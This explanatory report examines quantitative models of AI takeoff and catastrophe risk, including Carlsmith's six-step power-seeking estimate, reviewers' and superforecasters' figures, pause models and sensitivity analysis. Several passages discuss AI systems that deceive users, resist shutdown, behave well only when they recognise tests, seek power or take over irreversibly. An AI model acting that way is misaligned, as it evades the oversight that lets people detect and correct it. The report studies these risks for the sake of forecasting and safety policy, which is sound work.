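Even if each round is shorter than the last, the total time can grow without limit, as it does when the rounds take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on. Ord describes a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the total time is finite. AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The rounds last two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years.

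The theorem doesn't rule out the *AI 2027* curve, because a single new model that never failed would have an infinite horizon. For measures like software efficiency, though, Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Some rounds, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Growth could be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If monthly growth rates rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continued in that pattern, the level reached would still be finite at any date. Without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can't distinguish this kind of growth from growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Ruling out infinite growth also wouldn't make the process safe. As Ord notes, a steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of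 progress into each year.

Generation time, the time it takes to train one model and start on the next, can be measured early because companies already know it. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report it. Regular reports would show, before a full explosion began, whether generations were getting shorter. The minimum generation time would be harder to predict, because it would become visible only as generations stopped getting shorter.

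### Where software progress would stop

GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 or 100,000 times its 2025 level. Ord distinguishes several possible limits, including those of neural networks, silicon chips, the available training data and intelligence itself. Progress could stop at the limits of the present approach, far below what the best possible AI could achieve, so a limit estimated from the human brain or the laws of physics may be far too high for the systems that start an intelligence explosion.

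If progress slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached, GATE's lower ceiling would slow it by 10 per cent once software was 1,000 times as efficient as in 2025. Reaching that level would take more than six years if efficiency tripled each year. In Ann's forecast, a thousandfold gain takes about 16 months after full automation. A 10 per cent slowdown would still be hard to detect, because current estimates of software progress range from twofold to 50-fold a year. On Ann's path, software could therefore improve a thousandfold before anyone had good evidence of where the ceiling was.

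## Assessing the probabilities in models of AI catastrophe

Some modellers also estimate how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe. Takeoff speed is one input, because a fast takeoff leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Most of these models split the path to catastrophe into steps. The modeller estimates the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the estimates. If several paths lead to catastrophe, the modeller calculates the probability of each and adds them.

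The method used in models of AI catastrophe comes from nuclear engineering. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split a reactor accident into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. This works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine can fail. The method is harder to apply to general-purpose AI systems, because people use them in situations that nobody has listed.

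### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy first released in April 2021. The calculation covers AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. In the paper, an existential catastrophe is a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential.

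Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities, and ten did so for nearly every step. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become feasible to build by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
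| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
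| Overall | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Suppose two readers accept his figures for feasibility, incentives and the final step, but disagree about the three probabilities in between. An optimist who enters 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.15 per cent, while a pessimist who enters 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 28 per cent, about 190 times as much.

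Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the steps gave overall probabilities of about 1 and 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall probability to more than 10 per cent. He gave only the new total, so readers cannot tell from it which steps he had changed his mind about.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

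Two more reviewers gave totals but did not fill in all six steps as the others did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the risk above 77 per cent, and an anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001 per cent. The median of all twelve is between 2 and 3.5 per cent. The lowest total, 0.00002 per cent, came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave a 0.1 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5 per cent chance that the damage would grow into permanent loss of power. Excluding Thorstad, the lowest figures for those steps among the ten reviewers are 15 and 20 per cent respectively.

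The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps of Carlsmith's argument multiply to 42 per cent, twice his figure, but their medians for the last three multiply to only 0.5 per cent, compared with his 25 per cent. They mostly expected people to contain the damage even if safe systems turned out to be hard to build.

The product of the six medians is 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the group's overall estimate of 1 per cent. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians. But an auditor couldn't reproduce the overall estimate by multiplying the published medians.

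### How multiplication can mislead

The six probabilities are hard to estimate because each depends on the ones before it. Suppose a modeller thinks the optimist and the pessimist above are equally likely to be right about the three disputed steps. The risk is then halfway between 0.15 and 28 per cent, or about 14 per cent. If the modeller instead averages their probabilities for each step before multiplying, the inputs are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.45, and the total is 6 per cent.

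The second calculation is wrong because the probability of each later step isn't adjusted for the steps before it. If safe systems turn out to be hard to build, the pessimist is probably right, so the later steps become more likely. The correct inputs are 0.45, 0.83 and 0.77. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to adjust their later estimates in this way.

He also notes that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three steps, whose probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent again multiply to about 5 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately made the figures consistent.

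Soares objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, may be the outcome that depends on many steps. If survival requires five successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, its probability is only 33 per cent. Someone reluctant to go above 80 per cent for any step will therefore estimate a higher risk by listing what must go right for survival than by listing what must go wrong for catastrophe.

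The six steps also leave out some paths, such as disasters caused by systems that don't fit Carlsmith's definition. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't follow the six steps exactly. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the six steps multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the overall risk at 65 per cent. He too worried about the bias from multiplying many steps.

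### What evidence could change each step

Evidence since 2022 has largely settled whether such systems are feasible and whether companies have reasons to build them. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work, and most of the forecasts in earlier sections put full automation of AI research years away rather than decades. But setting both probabilities to 100 per cent only raises Carlsmith's overall probability from 5 to 10 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is in the steps this evidence doesn't address.

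Tests provide some evidence about how hard it is to build safe systems. A single test can show that a system can deceive its users or resist shutdown. Many tests can put an upper limit on estimates of how often it does so. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, its rate of misbehaviour in similar situations is probably below 0.1 per cent. That could still mean up to a thousand failures a day if people put it in a million such situations.

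It is harder to infer from good behaviour in a test how a system will behave elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a list of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. A system that knows this could behave well only when people are checking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new system has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous and that a safe system would pass the tests 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 7 per cent. If a dangerous system can recognise the tests and would therefore pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 39 per cent.

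Researchers could estimate how many misbehaving AI systems would pass safety tests, at least among existing systems, by training some to misbehave and counting how many the tests miss. For systems more capable than any yet built, the modeller has to assume a figure. The model therefore also depends on how well today's test results apply to those systems, but modellers usually don't list this assumption among the inputs.

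Incidents outside the laboratory can raise or lower the estimated probability that deployed systems will do great damage. An incident shows that a system can cause harm, which makes greater harm more plausible, but it may also frighten companies and governments into taking precautions. Carlsmith expected a good number of such warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways that useful warnings could fail to come, and Soares expected people to respond badly even if they came. A count of incidents can't show whether to raise or lower the estimate without evidence of how people responded.

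Nobody can observe how often a trillion-dollar AI failure leads to permanent loss of control, because no such failure has happened. Other disasters are poor substitutes as evidence. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, far above his threshold, yet the virus never came close to taking power from humanity. A virus also can't plan to take power, as an AI might.

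The last step depends on how good a future without human control would be, which is partly a question of values that experiments can't settle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, gave this step 50 per cent because the values of the AI systems in control might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. The superforecasters gave it 40 per cent, which implies they thought permanent loss of human power was more likely than not to stop short of an existential catastrophe.

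### How an example became an input

Guesses about catastrophe can also enter formal models, where they look more like measurements. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considered a rule under which independent assessors would estimate each AI company's risk and the government would cap it. The assessors would rely partly on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The paper supposed, "for the sake of example", that going from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed. It put the chance of irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 per cent, or around 40 per cent under the rule.

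In a simple branching model using these figures, if the government has an even chance of adopting the rule, the overall risk is the average of 75 and 40 per cent, or 57.5 per cent. The AI Futures Project also converted the 40 per cent into an average of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three leading companies. That rate is about right for an 18-month takeoff, but if the rule extended the takeoff to 30 months, a 40 per cent total would correspond to only about 0.6 per cent a month for each company.

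Three months later, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used both probabilities to calibrate a model of whether rival countries could keep to a pause in AI development. The model works with a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

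A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = 1.39, and 40 per cent to H = 0.51. Gan scales the hazard to give a 75 per cent risk, then sets the rate at which safety research reduces danger so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk to 40 per cent. That rate is 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 per cent.

That rate mostly restates two round numbers from an AI Futures Project example, although it looks like an estimate of how productive safety research is and Gan's list of parameters gives it to five significant figures. If the example had used 60 per cent instead of 40, the same calculation would give about 0.037 a month, and a year of research would cut the hazard by only 36 per cent. Gan also applies the 40 per cent to a 12-month pause, but it originally described a system of risk limits.

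Gan calls the figures judgements and says they describe a scenario. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, which changes the results a great deal. With the scenario's own risks, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time at the higher figure and 28 per cent at the lower. At the standard cost of monitoring, both countries would have reason to keep to an agreement from about month 6 to month 10 of the pause at the higher figure, and for only the first few days at the lower.

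Some results depend even more on another assumption, about when the danger ends. If the leading country pauses for a year, the chance of catastrophe is 29 per cent if the danger ends once either country completes its takeoff, but 94 per cent if the other country's takeoff continues and remains dangerous. This difference comes from a rule about when the simulation stops, so readers could not find it by checking the input probabilities.

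### Misuse models have more steps that people can measure

Models of how criminals might use AI have better evidence to work with. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate expected harm roughly as

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20 per cent, the expected damage slightly more than doubles.

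Researchers can estimate all four factors for the period before AI from records of past attacks, but these records provide much less evidence about rare mass-casualty attacks. For example, thirty years without a certain type of attack limits its yearly probability only to below about 10 per cent, and only under the conditions of those years. Researchers can measure part of AI's effect by testing how often people complete a step with and without its help.

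In December 2025 the same group applied the method to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine types of attack. They took baseline figures from threat reports and case studies, then asked how each factor would change if criminals had AI systems that reached given scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

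In a Delphi study of one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The researchers then used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn the estimated ranges into a distribution for the total harm.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. Across the scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, and no single factor was the main cause. A company that monitored only AI's effect on the success rate would therefore miss much of the added risk.

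Linking benchmark scores to real attacks still depends on judgement. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models gave narrower ranges than the experts did, especially for highly capable AI. Those ranges could be overconfident, because people know least about highly capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

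Even so, modellers can check a model of this type against actual losses and revise it if, for example, it predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten but yearly losses hardly change. Carlsmith's probability of permanent loss of control can't be checked this way while there is still time to use a correction.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers support this argument. Although the reviewers read the same report, their highest overall probability was millions of times the lowest.

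Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that an analyst needs a list of what could happen before assigning probabilities, and that many possible harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined. When such a list is impossible, they write, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

They still recommend making numerical estimates. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Repeating the exercise would produce more scenarios, but nobody could know how many were still missing.

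Defenders of the probabilities reply that governments have to make decisions anyway. As the AI Futures Project points out, regulators can't wait to learn from failures if a single failure would be irreversible. Carlsmith makes the more modest argument that rough numbers are clearer than phrases such as "significant risk" and make disagreements easier to discuss. The reviews support him, since the step-by-step figures show that the superforecasters disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after things started to go wrong.

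Another common defence is that we can score forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, and trust the more accurate ones about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence on this. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups argued for months and still disagreed considerably about the chances of extinction.

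By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the topics, which included AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy. The two groups' similar accuracy on nearer-term questions gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction. Within each group, individuals' accuracy could still be related to their views on extinction.

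Even a clear difference in accuracy would be hard to apply to extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each 3 per cent, and none of the disasters happens. The result favours the first forecaster by about eight to one, so a hundred such questions can provide some evidence of who is better at judging small probabilities of that type. But human extinction is a single question, and skill at forecasting benchmark scores or solar power may not carry over to it.

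Better questions can at least separate the reasons for disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later panel that considered the chance that AI would directly kill more than 10 per cent of humanity. On many questions, the panel gave forecasts for specific scenarios of AI progress. People who expect different speeds of progress can then find out whether they also disagree about how dangerous a given speed would be.

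How much the unreliability of these probability estimates matters depends on the decision. Suppose a rule would halve the risk of catastrophe. On a simple comparison of expected losses, it is worth adopting if it costs less than half the probability of catastrophe times the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. If the rule costs a thousandth of that value, the risk has to be above 0.2 per cent, and ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers put it higher. If the rule costs a hundredth, the risk has to be above 2 per cent. Six reviewers would then favour the rule, four would oppose it, and two would find it a close call.

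## Running a sensitivity analysis and reading it correctly

Whether a rule is worthwhile can depend on a model's uncertain estimate, so it helps to know which inputs affect that estimate most. An auditor finds this out with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input and leave the rest at their default values. Davidson's rough calculation of takeoff, before he adds AI's help with research, gives about eight years for an effective FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report gives two to three years for a gap of two. Halving the gap cuts the time by more than half because a developer can cover roughly the first order of magnitude quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run.

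A smaller gap shortens takeoff but can delay full automation, because AI then does less to speed up research along the way. An auditor should therefore test the length of takeoff and its date separately.

This method's weakness is that its results depend on the defaults. Suppose progress explodes only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast. Both inputs look irrelevant if the defaults are slow, because speeding up one alone changes nothing, but both look decisive if the defaults are fast, because slowing either one prevents the explosion. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that Davidson's published analysis of this type could mislead for this reason.

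Sometimes changing one input alone makes little sense. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating growth of time horizons with steady doubling, and his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date became 2030. He wasn't sure he should have left the other inputs unchanged, because someone who expects steady growth interprets time horizons differently and might choose a different one as the requirement for an Automated Coder.

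METR made its test less dependent on default values. It set one input of its small model at a time to a series of values, drew the others at random each time, and plotted the median year of 99 per cent automation. That year moved most with β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and with 1/v, the slowness of automation. The other inputs had modest effects.

### Letting every input vary

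A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 random draws for Davidson's model. The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives a takeoff of 0.3 years at the 1st percentile and 28 years at the 99th. These percentiles leave out the 11 per cent of draws in which AI hasn't automated the whole economy by 2100. Some of those draws probably have very slow takeoffs, so the full distribution should have a longer upper tail.

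The spread doesn't show which input caused it. The reviewer suggested calculating the correlation between each input and the output across all the draws, which takes almost no extra computation once the simulation has run. But a correlation can miss an input whose effect changes direction partway through its range, or one that matters only in combination with another.

### Splitting the variance

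The first-order Sobol index is the expected share of the variance in the output that would vanish if we knew one input exactly:

S_i = 1 − E[Var(Y | x_i)] / Var(Y)

Y is the output, x_i is the input, and Var(Y | x_i) is the variance left in Y after we learn x_i. E averages that variance over the possible values of x_i.

The example with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let efficiency and capability each have an even chance of improving fast or slowly, independently of each other, and let Y be 1 if progress explodes and 0 if it doesn't. An explosion then has a probability of 1/4, and the variance of Y is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If we learn that efficiency is slow, there is no explosion and no variance. If we learn that it is fast, everything depends on capability, and the variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The average of the two is 1/8, so

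S_efficiency = 1 − (1/8) / (3/16) = 1/3

Capability also has an index of 1/3. The indices add up to only 2/3, although knowing both inputs would remove all the variance. The remaining third comes from interaction, because the effect of each input depends on the other. If the output were the sum of two independent inputs, the indices would add up to 1.

A low first-order index therefore doesn't prove that an input is unimportant. To prove that, the auditor needs the total index, which is the share of the variance that would remain if we knew every other input. In the example, the total index is 2/3 for each input.

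For a larger model, a computer can run pairs of draws that share the value of one input and differ in all the others. The index is the covariance of the paired outputs divided by the variance of the output. In the example, both draws in a pair explode one time in eight, so the covariance is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, which is again a third of the variance of 3/16.

### Tadepalli's simulation

In October 2026, Tadepalli applied this method to the model with separate returns to efficiency and capability, drawing six inputs 200,000 times. The growth rates in the table are in log points, so a rate of 0.92 means multiplying by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year.

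| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, log points a year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research inputs, log points a year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| How quickly the share of work in longer tasks shrinks (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
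| Growth of time horizons, log points a year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, which happens in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent only the capability return exceeds 1, in 7 per cent only the efficiency return does, and in 7 per cent neither does. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws.

Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent "is not the probability of an SIE" (software intelligence explosion). It is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change it. For example, in 56 per cent of draws, the efficiency return exceeds 1. That share would have been about 74 per cent if the simulation had used only the study of what it costs to run models, rather than giving it half the weight.

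The sensitivity indices are more useful than the 49 per cent figure. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance on average, which is equivalent to moving from even odds to about five to one for or against an explosion. Almost none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth. In the fastest fifth, efficiency always grows faster than research inputs, so only the capability condition can fail.

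The six indices add up to 0.61, so the other 0.39 of the variance comes from interactions. Tadepalli also reports that learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24 per cent of the variance, which gives efficiency progress a total index of 0.76. Interactions that involve efficiency progress therefore account for about 0.31 of the variance, and interactions among the other five inputs account for 0.08.

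Some of this interaction exists only because the output is a yes or a no. If the output is instead the logarithm of the efficiency return, there is no interaction, because that logarithm is the log of efficiency progress minus the log of research input growth, and the variances of independent terms add. Efficiency progress then accounts for 85 per cent of the variance and input growth for 15 per cent.

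Published rates of efficiency progress imply very different returns when divided by the same growth of research inputs, 0.86:

| Efficiency growth, log points a year | What it measures | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.10 |
| 0.92 | Training compute for image recognition (also the pooled baseline) | 1.07 |
| 1.17 | Cost of running openly available models | 1.36 |
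| 2.30 | Anson Ho's judgement of tenfold yearly progress, counting all training | 2.67 |

These rates measure different things, so better data on each of them wouldn't make them agree.

### How to misread the indices

An input with too narrow a range looks unimportant. If a modeller narrowed the 95 per cent range for efficiency progress to 0.76 to 1.12 and changed nothing else, its share of the variance in the log of the efficiency return would fall from 85 to 26 per cent without any new measurements.

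Tadepalli's range for efficiency progress may be too narrow, because it averages the uncertainty within each of the four studies but leaves out most of the disagreement between them. The lowest estimate, 0.09, has a sixth of the weight in the baseline, yet the simulation almost never draws a value that low. Drawing from the four studies in proportion to their weights would barely change how often the efficiency return exceeds 1 (about 57 per cent instead of 56), because the higher estimates offset the lowest one.

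The index of 0.00 for time-horizon growth also depends on the chosen range, which covers only the trend since 2023. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew by about 1.29 log points a year, which is below that range. The index is also low because the capability return is usually well above 1, so a moderate change in it seldom affects the outcome. For the same reason, k has an index of only 0.02, so it isn't a priority even though its baseline estimate rests on just 15 tasks longer than four hours.

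A sensitivity analysis gives no index to an input that the modeller left out. Tadepalli's model omits the weight of computing power for experiments. With Ann's weight of zero, an explosion requires the efficiency return to exceed 1. Ben's weight of two thirds raises that threshold to 3, which only about 1 per cent of draws exceed. If the two weights were equally likely, explosions would occur in about a quarter of draws. The omitted weight would then have an index of roughly 0.3, and the index for efficiency progress would fall from 0.45 to about 0.16.

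A switch in the code can hide an input in the same way. Developers can often get better results from an AI model by running it for longer, which lets them use less computing power in training. Davidson's model has a switch for including this trade-off, but he left it off. The reviewer thought this was a serious problem because the outputs were very sensitive to the trade-off.

Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they came from unrelated sources, but inputs from unrelated sources can still be correlated. If software is improving faster than the studies suggest, the estimates of efficiency progress and of software's share of time-horizon growth are probably both too low. The two conditions for an explosion would then hold together more often than in independent draws. The effect on the headline figure is limited, because if one condition holds in 56 per cent of draws and the other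 in 85 per cent, both hold in between 41 and 56 per cent, whatever the correlation.

Correlations had a larger effect in the other two models. In Davidson's simulation, the training requirement limits the FLOP gap, which lowers the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens the median takeoff from about five years to four. In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters deliberately linked how fast AI improves at coding to how fast its research taste improves. Progress after full automation accelerates at least as sharply as in their earlier model in 17 per cent of all simulations, and in 35 per cent of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If the forecasters had drawn the inputs independently, the early arrival of a superhuman coder would have been weaker evidence of a fast takeoff.

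Correlated inputs also change what an index means, because learning the value of one provides information about the others. The indices can then add up to more than 1, so an auditor can't treat the difference between 1 and their sum as the effect of interactions.

A narrow range of outputs may reflect only shared assumptions. Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and Cotra's Bio Anchors gives 2053 for a similar milestone. The ten-year difference is small for such uncertain forecasts, but both models use the same distribution for the training requirement.

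The same problem can arise within one model when a modeller settles a dispute before choosing the range. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculated returns to software of 2.9 from progress in image recognition. He lowered this to 2.2 because research effort had probably grown faster than the data showed, to 1.7 because some of the gains looked like one-offs, and to 1.1 because returns should fall before AI can do all cognitive tasks. Each step is defensible, but he thought a larger final cut would also be reasonable, and that would put the value below 1. A narrow range around 1.1 would hide these choices.

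### Comparing whole models

Even perfectly estimated Sobol indices measure only how the inputs affect the output under one set of equations. To test the equations themselves, a modeller has to change them and check whether the answer still holds. This is the strongest form of sensitivity analysis and the hardest to do systematically, because nobody can list every reasonable model or sample them at random.

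Davidson's results show how much the structure can matter. With his best-guess inputs, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or the economy, and about five years if it does. The median from the full Monte Carlo simulation is only another two years shorter.

The reviewer also questioned whether Davidson's model should multiply computing power by software efficiency. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with computing power. The reviewer extrapolated this from training runs of 10^24 operations to runs of 10^36 and found that Davidson's equation would underestimate the benefit of transformers by a factor of about 150. With three such inventions, the error would grow to a factor of several million. An extrapolation over 12 orders of magnitude is too speculative to be a usable estimate, but changing the model's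 inputs would not have revealed the problem at all.

The AI Futures Project's change of model is the best-documented case. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the delay to correcting how the model treats early AI's help with research. It attributes about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower projected growth in staff and computing power, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments in the model.

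The model's structure affected takeoff at least as much. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the new one, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, given median inputs and improvement only in research taste. Progress still accelerates in 38 per cent of simulations. Most of the change seems to come from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more, for now, than evidence about parameter values.

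The published results for these two models are hard to compare exactly, because Epoch AI calls its own ranking of inputs for Davidson's model "superficial" and the sensitivity analysis of the AI Futures Model tested different outputs. But in both models, direct evidence about an influential input will come mostly during takeoff. The reviewer thought the FLOP gap was probably the most important input to Davidson's model, and takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends heavily on how AI's research taste improves. Tadepalli's most influential input can be measured now, largely because that model is used to assess whether recent trends could sustain an explosion rather than how long one would take.

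### Deciding what to measure

Influence and evidence class together determine what to do about an input. An input with a lot of influence is worth measuring if someone could obtain the evidence in time. If the evidence will come too late, the forecaster should report bounds or separate scenarios instead of averaging over a guessed distribution. If an input has little influence, even in combination with others, the current estimate is good enough.

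| Input | Influence | Evidence class | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | High (index 0.45) | Public data for open models, company data for the best ones | Measure running costs at fixed performance |
| Growth of research inputs | Moderate (0.11) | Company data | Require disclosure |
| Weight of experiments in research | No index, but probably high | Company data and experiment | Add to the model, then run trials |
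| Growth of time horizons | Low (0.00) in this model | Public data | Use the current estimate |
| Improvement in AI's research taste | High for takeoff speed | Experiment up to human level, then only during takeoff | Measure what is possible now, use scenarios beyond |
| Effective FLOP gap | High for takeoff speed | Observable only during takeoff | Report separate scenarios |
| Chance that a major AI failure becomes permanent loss of control | High for catastrophe risk | Not estimable | Report results for low and high values |

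For the FLOP gap, the scenarios could come from Davidson's rough calculation. Without any speedup from AI, crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two to three years, four would take about eight years, and eight would take about 18. A government can check whether a policy would work in all three cases. Averaging the cases would hide the fact that a policy works only in the slowest one.

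The auditor should choose the cut-off for "high" influence with a decision in mind. An input can account for much of the variance in a forecast date without changing what a government should do, for example if it only moves the date between 2060 and 2090. An input with a small sensitivity index can still matter because a few of its values would make a policy fail.

A measurement can also turn out to be less useful than its index suggests, because the index is an average over all its possible results. If efficiency progress turned out to be 0.5 log points a year, Tadepalli's model would rule out an explosion for any growth of research inputs in the range. If it turned out to be 0.92, the outcome would still be close to 50-50, and the efficiency condition would depend entirely on whether research inputs were growing faster or slower than that. Research input growth, which has an index of only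 0.11 today, would become the next thing to measure, so the auditor should recalculate the indices after every important measurement.

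## Deciding how much confidence a model's output deserves

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most affect a model's output, but not whether that output is accurate. Some takeoff models are now old enough for us to compare their predictions with what has happened.

### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system with that year's algorithms, and when a developer could afford it. Cotra based the first estimate on a weighted average of several comparisons with biology. One used the total computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. The main ones started from the computing power of a human brain and assumed different lengths for the task the system had to learn, from seconds to years. The date when training became affordable then depended on how fast chip prices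 fell, spending rose and algorithms improved. The median date was about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares these inputs with later data. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But she projected that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the measured rate was about 200 per cent. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, instead of the 3.6-fold that the retrospective attributes to her and Davidson.

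Division gives a rough idea of how much each error mattered. The retrospective puts 2020's best system about twelve orders of magnitude short of human-level AI.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured algorithmic progress only | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| Measured growth in computing power only | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
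| Both measured | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than 2050 largely because the division leaves out the slowdown in spending growth that Cotra expected. Algorithmic progress accounts for six to nine of the ten years between the first row and the last, depending on which error one corrects first.

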